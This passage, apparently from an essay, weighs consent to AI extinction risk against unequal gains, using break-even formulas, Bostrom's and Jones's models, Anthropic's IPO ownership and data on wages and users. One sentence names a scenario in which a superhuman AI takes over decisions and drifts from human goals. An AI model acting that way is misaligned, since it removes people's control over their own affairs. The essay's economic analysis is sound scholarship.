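If developers must wait for permission, people who might have benefited will die in the meantime. Bostrom observes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put the signatories' ban into practice, possibly for decades, and would mean giving up some beneficial AI capabilities. Nobody knows how many deaths superintelligence would prevent, but a patient with an incurable illness could fairly ask who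 consented to the ban on her behalf.

One answer is that developers would be creating a new danger, while a ban would only leave an existing one in place. Many people think this difference matters morally, but it won't comfort a patient who would die waiting. A more convincing answer is that developing AI and banning it both need a public mandate. The deaths from waiting are then a reason to tell voters what they would lose under a ban, and perhaps to hold the vote soon, but they don't give developers the right to decide alone.

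A developer also could not look up the correct level of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept before wanting to halt AI development. His own is 2 percent, because he hopes that AI would protect humanity from other threats. Häggström puts his own far below the current danger, which he judges to be in double digits. Aaronson treats the number as a matter of individual judgement, so neither man has an obvious basis for imposing his on the other.

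Any limit people agree to has to cover the total risk, because separate dangers add up, as with the ten rival projects. Häggström warns that even at a 2 percent risk of extinction per model, a few dozen releases would make extinction more likely than survival. James makes a similar point about driving. The chance of killing someone on one trip to the shop may be too small for a driver to consider, but a regulator who knows about thousands of trips has to take it into account. Asking voters to approve one model at a time would hide the total risk they were accepting.

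### Agreement under pressure

Even clear consent may mean little if people had no adequate alternative. Scanlon describes a technician trapped in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. The station must interrupt the broadcast to rescue him, however many viewers are watching. Yet it is permissible for society to build transmission towers, knowing that the work will injure some people. James suggests that the difference may lie in whether the workers took on the risk voluntarily, and that this could depend on whether they had adequate alternative jobs.

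Poor countries may be in the position of workers without alternatives. The LessWrong author whose complaint opened the discussion expected the leading powers to offer other nations money and technology in return for cooperation. A government whose clinics depend on an American AI system might agree to a dangerous project because it feared losing access. Its agreement would then be almost no evidence that its citizens accepted the risk.

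Poor people's consent can still count. The smallholder may understand the gamble and want the money, and overruling her for her own good would take away the say that this position is supposed to give her. It makes more sense to judge her consent by what would happen if she refused. Her agreement is good evidence that she wants the deal if she could refuse and keep her clinic and everything else she had before, but not if the people asking for permission could punish her for refusing.

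## How equal exposure produces unequal net prospects

Even if the smallholder could refuse without being punished, she would still have to work out how much danger was worth accepting. Her *break-even risk* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which she expects to be no worse off. The shareholder and the employee face the same catastrophe, but their break-even risks differ from hers because they have different things to gain and lose.

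### The break-even risk

Let *W*₀ be a person's well-being without AI, *W*₁ her well-being if AI succeeds, and *r* the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If death counts as 0, her expected well-being with AI is (1 − *r*) × *W*₁. She breaks even when this equals what she had before:

(1 − *r*) × *W*₁ = *W*₀

Solving for *r* gives:

*r* = 1 − *W*₀ / *W*₁

The smallholder's limit is 1 − 30/31, or about 3 percent. The employee's is 9 percent and the shareholder's is 33 percent. The 5 percent risk in the invented example exceeds the smallholder's limit but not the other two, so only she expects to lose.

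The order reverses if success raises everyone to the same high level of well-being. If that level is 200, the break-even risks are 60 percent for the shareholder, 70 percent for the employee and 85 percent for the smallholder. She now has the most reason to accept the gamble, because she would gain the most from success and lose the least in a catastrophe. The next table adds two cases between these extremes.

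| Break-even risk | Gains as in the example | Everyone gains 50% | Everyone gains 20 units | Everyone reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder (80 without AI) | 33% | 33% | 20% | 60% |
| Employee (60 without AI) | 9% | 33% | 25% | 70% |
| Smallholder (30 without AI) | 3% | 33% | 40% | 85% |

If AI raises everyone's well-being by the same percentage, all three have the same break-even risk, even though the shareholder gains 40 units and the smallholder 15. The poor have more reason than the rich to accept the risk if their percentage gain is larger, and less if it is smaller.

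These percentages depend on how bad death is. If it were 20 units worse than the example assumes, the limits in the first column would fall to 29, 7 and 2 percent. They also depend on the dangers people face without AI. Suppose something else has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and successful AI would remove that danger. The smallholder's expected well-being without AI is then 28.5 instead of 30, and her break-even risk rises from 3 to 8 percent. A 5 percent AI risk, which she had reason to refuse before, would now leave her slightly better off in expectation.

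### Bostrom's 97 percent

The best-known argument that people should accept a large risk resembles the last column of the table. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, better medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Someone who always faced that risk would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when:

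(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Any risk below about 97 percent meets this condition, because 1 − 40/1,400 is about 0.97. The calculation uses the break-even formula with years of life in place of well-being.

A more general version allows for the quality of life as well as its length:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual risks of death before and after the launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 percent. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent.

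The 97 percent figure is based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as the next year. In later models, Bostrom often discounts the future by 3 percent a year, so that a year of life 24 years from now counts about half as much as one today. With that discount rate, the limit for the simple choice falls to about 44 percent. Bostrom also points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, even though that gamble breaks even under the simple formula.

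When he includes safety research, many versions of his model favour developing the technology quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He does not recommend a 97 percent gamble, and he says the analysis does not, on its own, imply any particular policy.

### Who has reason to hurry

Bostrom recognises that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old people have more reason to hurry than young people, who are more likely to live until a safer launch. Ill people may not survive a delay either, and poor or miserable people would lose less if an early launch failed and gain more if it succeeded. People in poor countries can also expect to die sooner, on average, than people in rich ones.

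Many philosophers and economists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should generally favour an earlier launch than people who weigh everyone's interests equally. This seriously challenges anyone who defends a long delay on behalf of the poor. If superintelligence would cure the smallholder's diseases and end her poverty, a comfortable employee who insists on waiting is protecting a much better life than hers while she stays sick and poor.

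But the argument assumes that she would get the cure. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. He leaves both possibilities outside the scope of his paper. That is reasonable for a study of timing, but without knowing how the gains would be shared, we can't tell whether the poor have the most reason to accept the risk or the least.

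To see how much difference this makes, suppose the smallholder has 30 years left without superintelligence.

| What she receives if the launch succeeds | Her break-even risk |
|---|---|
| The full treatment at once | 98% |
| The full treatment after 20 years | 96% |
| A 1 percent chance of the full treatment | 31% |
| Two more years of life and nothing else | 6% |

The second row assumes that her annual chance of dying stays the same while she waits. She has only about an even chance of surviving to receive the treatment, but 1,400 years is so long that the delay hardly changes the result. Even a 1 percent chance of treatment would justify a substantial risk. These numbers support Bostrom more than his critics might expect, at least if she values all future years equally. Poor people could still have good reason to gamble if the benefits spread slowly or unreliably, but not if they were permanently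 excluded.

Giving priority to the worst off can also be a reason to refuse the risk. In the original example, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe would give the shareholder a net gain of 16 units, while the employee would lose 7.2 and the smallholder 5.2. The total is still a gain of 3.6 units, but someone who counted the smallholder's units double would get −1.6 and reject the gamble. Bostrom favours an earlier launch when he gives priority to the worst off, but here the same principle would rule out a launch because the gains go mostly to someone who is already well off.

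### Killing 97 percent of people

One reader of Bostrom raised a different objection, based on a footnote in which he lets the probability of doom stand for the expected fraction of humanity a launch would kill. The reader asks us to imagine killing 97 percent of people now so that the other 3 percent can live another 1,400 years. If survivors are chosen at random, everyone has a 3 percent chance of living and can expect 42 more years of life on average (0.03 × 1,400). That is slightly more than the 40 more years they can expect now, so the simple model favours the killing.

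Almost everyone would find this killing monstrous. The reader argues that Bostrom's gamble is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because the killing would at least leave about 240 million survivors.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that the risk would be acceptable. He also suggested that holding a lottery and killing the losers may be morally different from letting a technology develop. The lottery gives everyone equal chances but extremely unequal outcomes, which matters to people who care about fairness ex post.

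The last reply is a weak reason to prefer the gamble when it carries a 97 percent chance of human extinction. The reader's comparison is consistent with Bostrom's arithmetic, but it shows that a person's break-even risk is the most risk she could sensibly accept for herself, and that a developer needs some further justification for imposing that risk on her, such as the consent Häggström demands.

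People who care about their families also have a reason to treat extinction differently from their own death. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) notes that having children can partly protect people against mortality but not against extinction. A parent might accept a 10 percent risk of dying in surgery but refuse a 10 percent risk of dying along with her children. A formula that counts only her own years of life gives the same answer in both cases.

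### Growth against extinction

While Bostrom's simplest model counts years of life, the economist Charles Jones begins with income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster economic growth against a chance of extinction. The final version came out in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). In the main model, society should use AI only if the one-time risk of extinction is below:

1 − *U*(no AI) / *U*(AI)

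*U* is the total well-being of society over time, so this is the break-even formula for a whole population. Without AI, incomes grow 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average.

The result depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this rate by relative risk aversion, which is higher when the value falls faster.

| Relative risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite income at once | Growth of 10% a year and lives of 200 years |
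|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is 2 or more, no amount of money can raise well-being above a certain limit, so infinite income justifies barely more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years of a good life don't lose value in the same way. Jones thinks a risk aversion of 1 or less gives unappealing results, since people would then accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income.

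*The A.I. Dilemma* treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, as in the reader's objection to Bostrom. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two differently and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

The calculation uses a *representative person*, an imaginary person who stands in for everyone and receives the average income. Economists often make this simplification when they study growth, because they want to explain the average. It is a much larger simplification when the question is whether a particular person should accept a danger.

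### What the average person hides

The three people in the invented example have an average well-being of about 57 without AI and 72 if it succeeds. These averages give a break-even risk of 22 percent, far above the employee's 9 percent and the smallholder's 3 percent.

A more realistic population would contain many more smallholders. Suppose a village of 100 people has 1 shareholder, 9 employees and 90 smallholders, with the same levels of well-being as before. Average expected well-being now breaks even at a risk of just over 5 percent. At a risk of 4 percent, the average still rises, but the 90 smallholders are worse off in expectation.

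Jones briefly considers differences in income. He expects people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, to be more willing than rich people to gamble with their lives for a much higher standard of living. His formula for well-being illustrates why. With a risk aversion of 2 and average American consumption of about $40,000 a year, it gives the following limits if AI permanently doubles everyone's consumption.

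| Annual consumption | Break-even risk if it doubles |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 16.7% |
| $40,000 | 7.7% |
| $200,000 | 1.4% |

But this assumes that everyone's consumption doubles. If the person with 200,000 dollars instead became ten times richer, her break-even risk would still be only 2.6 percent. The person with 20,000 dollars would have the same break-even risk after a rise of just 7 percent. A concentrated gain in money is therefore a poor reason even for rich people to accept a high risk of death.

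This also casts doubt on the shareholder's 33 percent limit. Under this formula, someone who already consumes 200,000 dollars a year could not reasonably accept a risk above 2.9 percent for any amount of money. A shareholder who accepts 33 percent must expect something besides money, such as a much longer life, or must care about extra wealth far more than the formula allows. How much better off he would be is an assumption of the invented example.

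The formula works badly at low incomes. Below about 5,700 dollars a year, it gives life a lower value than death, yet many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. Jones fitted the numbers to the average American, so we can't use them to judge what a poor smallholder should accept.

A similar problem affects *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026). The paper describes scenarios in which a superhuman AI takes over important decisions and may share human goals permanently, ignore them from the start or drift away from them later. It then calculates how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. With growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would accept up to a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction if risk aversion is 1. If risk aversion is 2, the limit falls to about 1 in 100,000.

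Growiec and Prettner's limit on acceptable risk is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9 percent for the same risk aversion, mostly because their representative person starts out much richer. They measure consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is no better than death. Their published limits fit a person who starts at about 47,000 times that level and has almost nothing left to gain from more money, while Jones's average American starts at only 7 times that level. For someone who starts at 10 times that level and has the same growth, Growiec and Prettner's formula gives a limit of about 5.5 percent.

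They do discuss unequal consumption when they ask what goals a powerful AI should have. An AI whose only goal was to help the worst-off person would redistribute consumption until everyone had the same amount, while one whose goal was to raise total consumption would ignore who received it. But they calculate their risk limits from one person's consumption, so they don't show how a planner should choose between people whose limits differ by a factor of several thousand.

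Averages can cause another problem when we convert safety into money. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the value American agencies put on a life, about 10 million dollars, or roughly 180 times average annual consumption. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to the average American. If a smallholder who consumes 1,000 dollars a year valued her life at the same multiple, avoiding that risk would be worth 1,800 dollars to her. A worldwide sum in dollars would then count the American's safety about 56 times as heavily as hers, only because he has more money. Jones's calculation is for the United States and avoids this mistake, but anyone extending it to the whole world would have to correct for it.

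### Models with unequal households

Some newer models allow people to own different amounts of AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), wealthy households own most of the AI systems that replace human workers, and households save to compete for control of them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) tracks the unequal ownership of labour, capital and AI. But the first model covers only scenarios of growth, and the second assumes that AI shares human goals, so neither weighs the gains against a catastrophe.

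*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models both shared catastrophe risk and unequal gains. Chen specified the model and wrote the preface, but AI agents produced most of the rest of the paper. The population consists of ordinary households and AI owners. A sudden leap in AI may kill everyone. Otherwise it raises total consumption, by 50 percent in the main example, but it may also halve the households' share of it. If it does, their consumption falls by a quarter, since 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

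If well-being is proportional to consumption, a household that expects this outcome has a break-even risk of 1 − 1/0.75, or about −33 percent. A negative number means that AI would be a bad deal for the household even if it were perfectly safe, so reducing the danger could not make it worthwhile unless people also shared the gains differently.

The households in Chen's model don't know whether a leap will raise or lower their share. In one example, a rise is more than twice as likely as a fall. Very cautious households still block AI, even though stopping it permanently lowers their consumption by 1 percent. They can't insure themselves against the bad outcome because they can't buy shares in the private companies that would profit from it.

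This is a plausible account of why people might oppose a technology that is good for them on average. But Chen warns in the preface that the proposition behind the result is correct only if there is no extinction risk. One problem is that the model gives extinction a value of 0 and every possible life a negative value, which makes extinction better than being alive. The result therefore helps us think about unequal gains, but we can't use it to work out how much shared danger the households should accept.

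### A narrower gap with everyone worse off

A higher shared risk can even appear to reduce inequality. At a 50 percent risk, the three people in the original example have expected well-being of 60, 33 and 15.5. The gap between the shareholder and the smallholder is 44.5 units, compared with 50 without AI, but all three have lower expected well-being than if nobody had built it.

| | Shareholder | Employee | Smallholder | Gap between top and bottom | Top divided by bottom |
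|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 2.7 |
| AI with 5% risk | 114 | 62.7 | 29.45 | 84.55 | 3.9 |
| AI with 20% risk | 96 | 52.8 | 24.8 | 71.2 | 3.9 |
| AI with 50% risk | 60 | 33 | 15.5 | 44.5 | 3.9 |
| AI with 90% risk | 12 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 3.9 |

A risk that kills everyone reduces each person's expected well-being by the same percentage. The shareholder starts with the most, so he loses the most units and the gap shrinks. Once the risk passes about 44 percent, the gap is smaller than it was without AI. If this gap were the only measure of fairness, a developer could make the arrangement fairer by making the system more dangerous.

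Ratios avoid this result. Growiec and colleagues use scale-free measures of inequality, which stay the same when everyone's income changes by the same proportion. In the example, the shareholder's expected well-being is 3.9 times the smallholder's at every level of risk short of certain catastrophe, compared with 2.7 times without AI. By this measure, AI makes their prospects less equal, and raising the risk doesn't offset that.

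Who seems to suffer most also depends on the measure. At a 50 percent risk, the shareholder has a net loss of 20 units and the smallholder 14.5, but she loses almost half of her expected well-being while he loses a quarter of his. Someone defending the smallholder who counted only units would therefore conclude that the shareholder had the bigger complaint.

Even a ratio doesn't show whether people are well off, because it is the same at a 5 percent risk as at 90 percent. At a 50 percent risk, all three net prospects are negative, so the narrower gap gives nobody a reason to accept the gamble.

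### When wealth buys protection

The catastrophe considered so far kills everyone, but many possible disasters would leave survivors. The panel forecasts quoted at the start were about events that kill a tenth of humanity. Bostrom worries that systems short of superintelligence could help people make more lethal biological weapons or could provoke a major war. In such a disaster, a rich person may be able to leave a dangerous city, pay a private doctor or live for months on stored food.

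Suppose a lesser catastrophe has a 5 percent probability and would kill 10 percent of shareholders, 40 percent of employees and 60 percent of smallholders. Survivors would return to the well-being they had without AI. The chance of dying in the catastrophe is then 0.5 percent for the shareholder, 2 percent for the employee and 3 percent for the smallholder. Their exposure is no longer equal, and the smallholder, who gains the least from AI, now faces the highest risk.

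If *s* is a person's chance of dying when the catastrophe occurs, her break-even risk becomes:

*r* = (*W*₁ − *W*₀) / [*W*₁ − (1 − *s*) × *W*₀]

When *s* is 1, nobody survives and this is the original formula.

| | Break-even risk, extinction | Chance of dying in the lesser catastrophe | Break-even risk, lesser catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 33% | 10% | 83% |
| Employee | 9% | 40% | 20% |
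| Smallholder | 3% | 60% | 5% |

Everyone can accept a higher probability of the lesser catastrophe, because some people survive it. But the shareholder's limit rises by 50 percentage points and the smallholder's by only 2. If the shareholder could influence how carefully developers worked, he would have much less reason than the smallholder to pay to prevent this kind of disaster. The argument that developers share everyone's danger is therefore weakest for catastrophes that money can help them survive.

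These death rates are invented, and wealth doesn't always protect people. Jones (2025) reports that Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States and more than 7 million worldwide. The United States thus had almost a fifth of the reported deaths with about 4 percent of the world's population, although many poor countries failed to record a large part of theirs. Within a rich country, an office worker could often stay home on full pay while a bus driver could not.

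Some disasters could be worse for the rich. In one scenario Growiec and Prettner describe, people come to depend on an AI that runs the whole economy, and then it stops working. Survivors have to rebuild with their own labour and whatever skills they have kept. A smallholder who still grew her own food might do better than an employee in a large city, and the shareholder's money would be of little use if nobody could deliver anything to him.

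## Who receives the gains from AI

In the invented example, successful AI adds 40 units to the shareholder's well-being and 1 to the smallholder's, and the verdict on her package depends on those two numbers. Nobody has measured the real gains in units of well-being, so we have to look at four kinds separately. Owners gain when their shares rise in value. Workers and governments gain if AI raises wages and national income. Users gain when a tool is worth more to them than they pay for it. People may also one day gain from medical and scientific discoveries that AI makes possible.

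### Owners

The most detailed ownership figures come from Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company raised 81.3 billion dollars, more than any company before it, and was briefly worth over 2 trillion dollars that day. The shares then fell back to close at just over 97 dollars, 17 percent above the offer price of 83, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

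The next table shows who held some of the largest stakes. The first three rows use figures from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The last row is an upper limit, calculated from the up to 20 percent of the offering that Anthropic reserved for small investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

| Holder | Share of the company | Value at the offer price |
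|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $161 billion |
| Google | 13.4% | $147 billion |
| The seven founders together | 12.6% | $139 billion |
| Small investors in the offering, at most | 1.5% | $16 billion |

Amazon and Google made a paper gain of roughly 260 billion dollars on Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg's calculation in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). They also profit from its growth by renting it chips and reselling its models. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about 240 million shares, worth some 23 billion dollars at the first day's closing price. All seven have promised to give away most of their wealth, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). Control is even more concentrated than ownership, because a company belonging to the founders was due to hold 50.1 percent of the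 votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Ownership may spread as the shares enter index funds, which hold shares in every large company. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, notes in the company's favour that many Americans own such funds through their workplace pensions. Amazon and Google also have millions of shareholders. These indirect holdings could give the employee in the invented example a small stake. They do little for the smallholder, who has no pension fund, and even in the United States rich households own most of the shares.

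An AI company can report a large loss while its investors gain, so such losses don't show that there are no gains to share. Anthropic reported a net loss of 80.7 billion dollars on revenue of 16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, but 72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The company had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and it had to record a loss when those notes became more valuable. Most of the loss was therefore a gain for the noteholders. Anthropic's operating loss was 693 million dollars, and its operations brought in 3.9 billion more in cash than it spent on them.

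Revenue across the AI industry goes to very few developers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes annualised revenue for Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai. In the first half of 2026, their combined annualised revenue was about 73 billion dollars, up from about 2 billion in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI received 72 billion of it. The comparison leaves out Google, whose AI income is hard to separate from the rest of its business. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about 50 billion dollars, according to The Wall Street Journal.

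Investors are still putting in far more than these developers earn. The United Nations panel cites a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle will spend 770 billion dollars on data centres and other capital goods in 2026. Much of that money goes to chipmakers and builders, who keep it even if the companies buying from them never profit from AI.

A share price depends on the profits investors expect, so it is itself a forecast. But the founders can sell some of their shares and spend the money now, which makes this gain more certain than a promised cure. Share prices also reveal little about the risk of extinction. An investor who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone has little reason to discount the shares much for that risk, because every other investment would also be worthless to him after the catastrophe. A company can therefore be worth 2 trillion dollars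 to its owners even if its project is a bad gamble for most people.

### Countries

Computing power is similarly concentrated. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, China had 15 percent, and all other countries shared 10 percent. Vashistha's figures, which count new capacity since 2022, show a smaller share for China and a larger one for the rest of the world, but the United States leads by a wide margin in both.

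In the same year, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions in the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91 percent of these models. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that smaller developers outside the United States and China, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, are also based in wealthy places.

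Some of the income does go to other countries. AI companies depend on a long supply chain, and at several steps one supplier has at least 80 percent of the world market. Two of these suppliers are in the Netherlands and Taiwan, neither of which is poor. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips.

The location of a data centre is only a rough guide to who profits from it. A Norwegian pensioner may own part of one in Texas through a fund, while the Texans living beside it may own none of it. The government that hosts a company also cannot always tax its profits. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies have long moved the ownership of software and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI where people use it, partly so that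 countries without AI developers would receive some of the revenue.

### Wages and national income

Most people live on wages or on what they grow, so AI's effect on work will probably matter more to them than its effect on share prices. The evidence so far is mixed. Research cited by the United Nations panel found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers. But Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

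Neither result provides much evidence about smallholders. Most studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, while about two-thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere. Fewer jobs in emerging economies are exposed to AI, so workers there may be less likely to lose their jobs, but they also have less to gain.

The panel thinks AI may reduce differences in skill within tasks but increase the gaps between firms, between countries, and between workers and owners. In several experiments, the least skilled workers improved most when they used AI for a particular task. A novice who uses AI to write almost as well as an expert could earn more, or the employer could pay both of them less.

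Irwin and colleagues cite a White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world output range from 1 to 45 percent. Even a large increase need not reach workers. In one scenario that the United Nations panel describes, machines take over nearly all tasks, output rises about tenfold, and labour's share of income falls from around 60 percent towards zero. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. If output rose to 1,000 and the workers' share fell to 5 percent, workers would receive 50 units and owners 950.

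History gives some support to both sides. In Britain between about 1790 and 1830, output per worker grew quickly while real wages stagnated, a period economic historians call Engels' pause. But wages eventually rose, and technology has since created many new kinds of work. By 2018, about 60 percent of American workers had jobs that did not exist in 1940. However, people found new work in the past by doing what machines could not, so this record would be a weak reason for optimism if machines could do the new jobs too.

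### Users

The best argument that AI's gains are not concentrated is the number of people who use AI. According to the United Nations panel, more than a billion people talk to AI systems every week, and many of them pay nothing. That is about one in eight people worldwide, far more than own AI companies.

AI use is less equal across countries. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the global South. Use had risen in both since the first half of the year, but the gap had widened slightly. These estimates are approximate because Microsoft based them on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in internet access and in the devices people use. Even so, most users probably live in the global South, because its population is several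 times larger.

National income explains only part of the difference in AI use between countries. Microsoft put use at 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates and about 28 percent in the United States, despite America's lead in developing the technology. Use also varies with company size within the United States. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites census figures showing that 42 percent of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI by August 2026, compared with 22 percent of all American businesses.

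Some people can't use AI at all because they are offline. The United Nations panel reports that this is a quarter of the world's population. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, put the figure at a third two weeks later, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Either estimate amounts to at least 2 billion people. Others are online but speak a language that AI systems handle badly, since developers train and test their models in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

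In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure how much Americans gain from generative AI by offering them a choice between keeping it for a month and giving it up for a sum of money. On average, users wanted $98 to give it up for a month. For about 82 million users over twelve months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024. The main developers earned about $7 billion from these products in the United States that year. If both figures are right, users received more than nine-tenths of the combined value.

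This result measures what people think a tool is worth to them, and they can be mistaken. In an experiment in Türkiye described by the United Nations panel, nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with or without AI. Compared with students who practised without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems but worse on a later test without the chatbot. Many of them would presumably have paid to keep it. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided the lower test scores.

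A survey of users also leaves out anyone who loses a job or falls victim to an AI-assisted scam. And it is hard to extend to poor countries, where a farmer might give up a useful tool for 5 dollars because she needs the money.

*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, spread the gains in another way. A hospital can adapt such a model to the local language and keep patients' records on its own computers, and the developer can't later cut off access or raise the price. The hospital still needs hardware and people who know how to use it. Open-weight models can also add to the risk of catastrophe, because their developers can't monitor misuse and users can remove the safeguards. Publishing a very capable model could therefore increase both the smallholder's share of the benefits and their chance of dying.

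Today's chatbots are also a poor reason to take new risks because, like the smallholder's vaccines, they would still be available if developers stopped building more powerful systems.

### Nordhaus's 2 percent

Defenders of unequal ownership can point to evidence from past innovations. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations and that nearly all of the rest went to consumers.

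When an innovation lowers a firm's costs, the firm can keep the savings as extra profit until competitors force it to cut its prices. Nordhaus used American data on nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the growth in productivity had turned into profit above the normal return on capital. He found that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that competition reduced those profits by about 20 percent a year.

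If AI followed this pattern, the smallholder's prospects could be much better than the invented example suggests. Suppose AI creates 1,000 units of well-being in a village of 100 people. The developer keeps 2.2 percent, or 22 units, and the other 99 people share the rest equally, getting almost 10 each. The smallholder would go from 30 units to nearly 40, and her break-even risk would rise from 3 percent to about 25 percent. The developer would still gain more than twice as much as she would, but she would have a strong reason to want the technology.

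Nordhaus's 2.2 percent may not hold for AI. It is an average over a whole economy, in which most innovators faced competitors who could copy them. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models, and the United Nations panel expects a small number of companies to dominate the market. Those companies may still compete fiercely, and cheap open-weight models could force prices down, so this objection is far from decisive.

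A more serious problem is that Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on capital. Suppose a company replaces a thousand clerks with a data centre and earns an ordinary 8 percent on its investment. None of that profit counts as the innovator's share, even though income that used to go to the clerks now goes to the data centre's owners. If AI replaced labour throughout the economy, innovators could keep 2 percent or less while owners of capital received almost everything.

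In his data, most of the gains went to consumers, most of whom had wages to spend. Someone who loses her income benefits little from lower prices. His estimate also covers only one rich country, and it doesn't show how the gains were divided among consumers there or how much reached people abroad.

Investors don't seem to expect such a small share either. If the 2 trillion dollars that Anthropic was briefly worth represented 2.2 percent of the value it will create, the total would be about 90 trillion dollars, or most of the world's annual output. Investors might believe that, or they might have overpaid, but it is at least as likely that they expect the company to keep a larger share than past innovators did.

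### Medicine and science

The largest gains people hope for from AI are medical. Bostrom's argument for accepting a large risk depends on a treatment that would add more than a thousand years to an average life, and no such treatment exists. So far, AI has mainly made research faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results, according to the United Nations panel. A predicted shape may help a chemist find a drug, but patients gain nothing until somebody tests the drug, makes it and sells it at a price they can afford.

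Some benefits already reach poor people. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and has saved the sight of thousands. The programme worked because clinics were already there to treat the patients it identified. In 12 countries, early-warning systems that combine weather data, satellite images and crop reports have triggered help such as cash payments before a food crisis fully developed, and households ate more varied meals and skipped fewer of them. A small farmer could benefit from such a system without using a computer.

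When the United Nations (2026) published the panel's findings, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the benefits of AI "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". The Indian programme fits that description, and it suggests that how much a future cure would help the smallholder depends at least as much on whether she has a clinic nearby as on who owns the patent.

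These examples also provide less support for building superintelligence than they might seem to. The panel credits most of the proven gains in health and farming to systems designed for a single task. Photographing a retina or forecasting a drought doesn't require a machine that could kill everyone. If developers can build these single-task systems without building superintelligence, benefits like these are no reason to accept its dangers. Developers of general systems can answer that a more capable AI might find cures that narrow tools never would, but that gain is still unproven.

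### The experts' warnings

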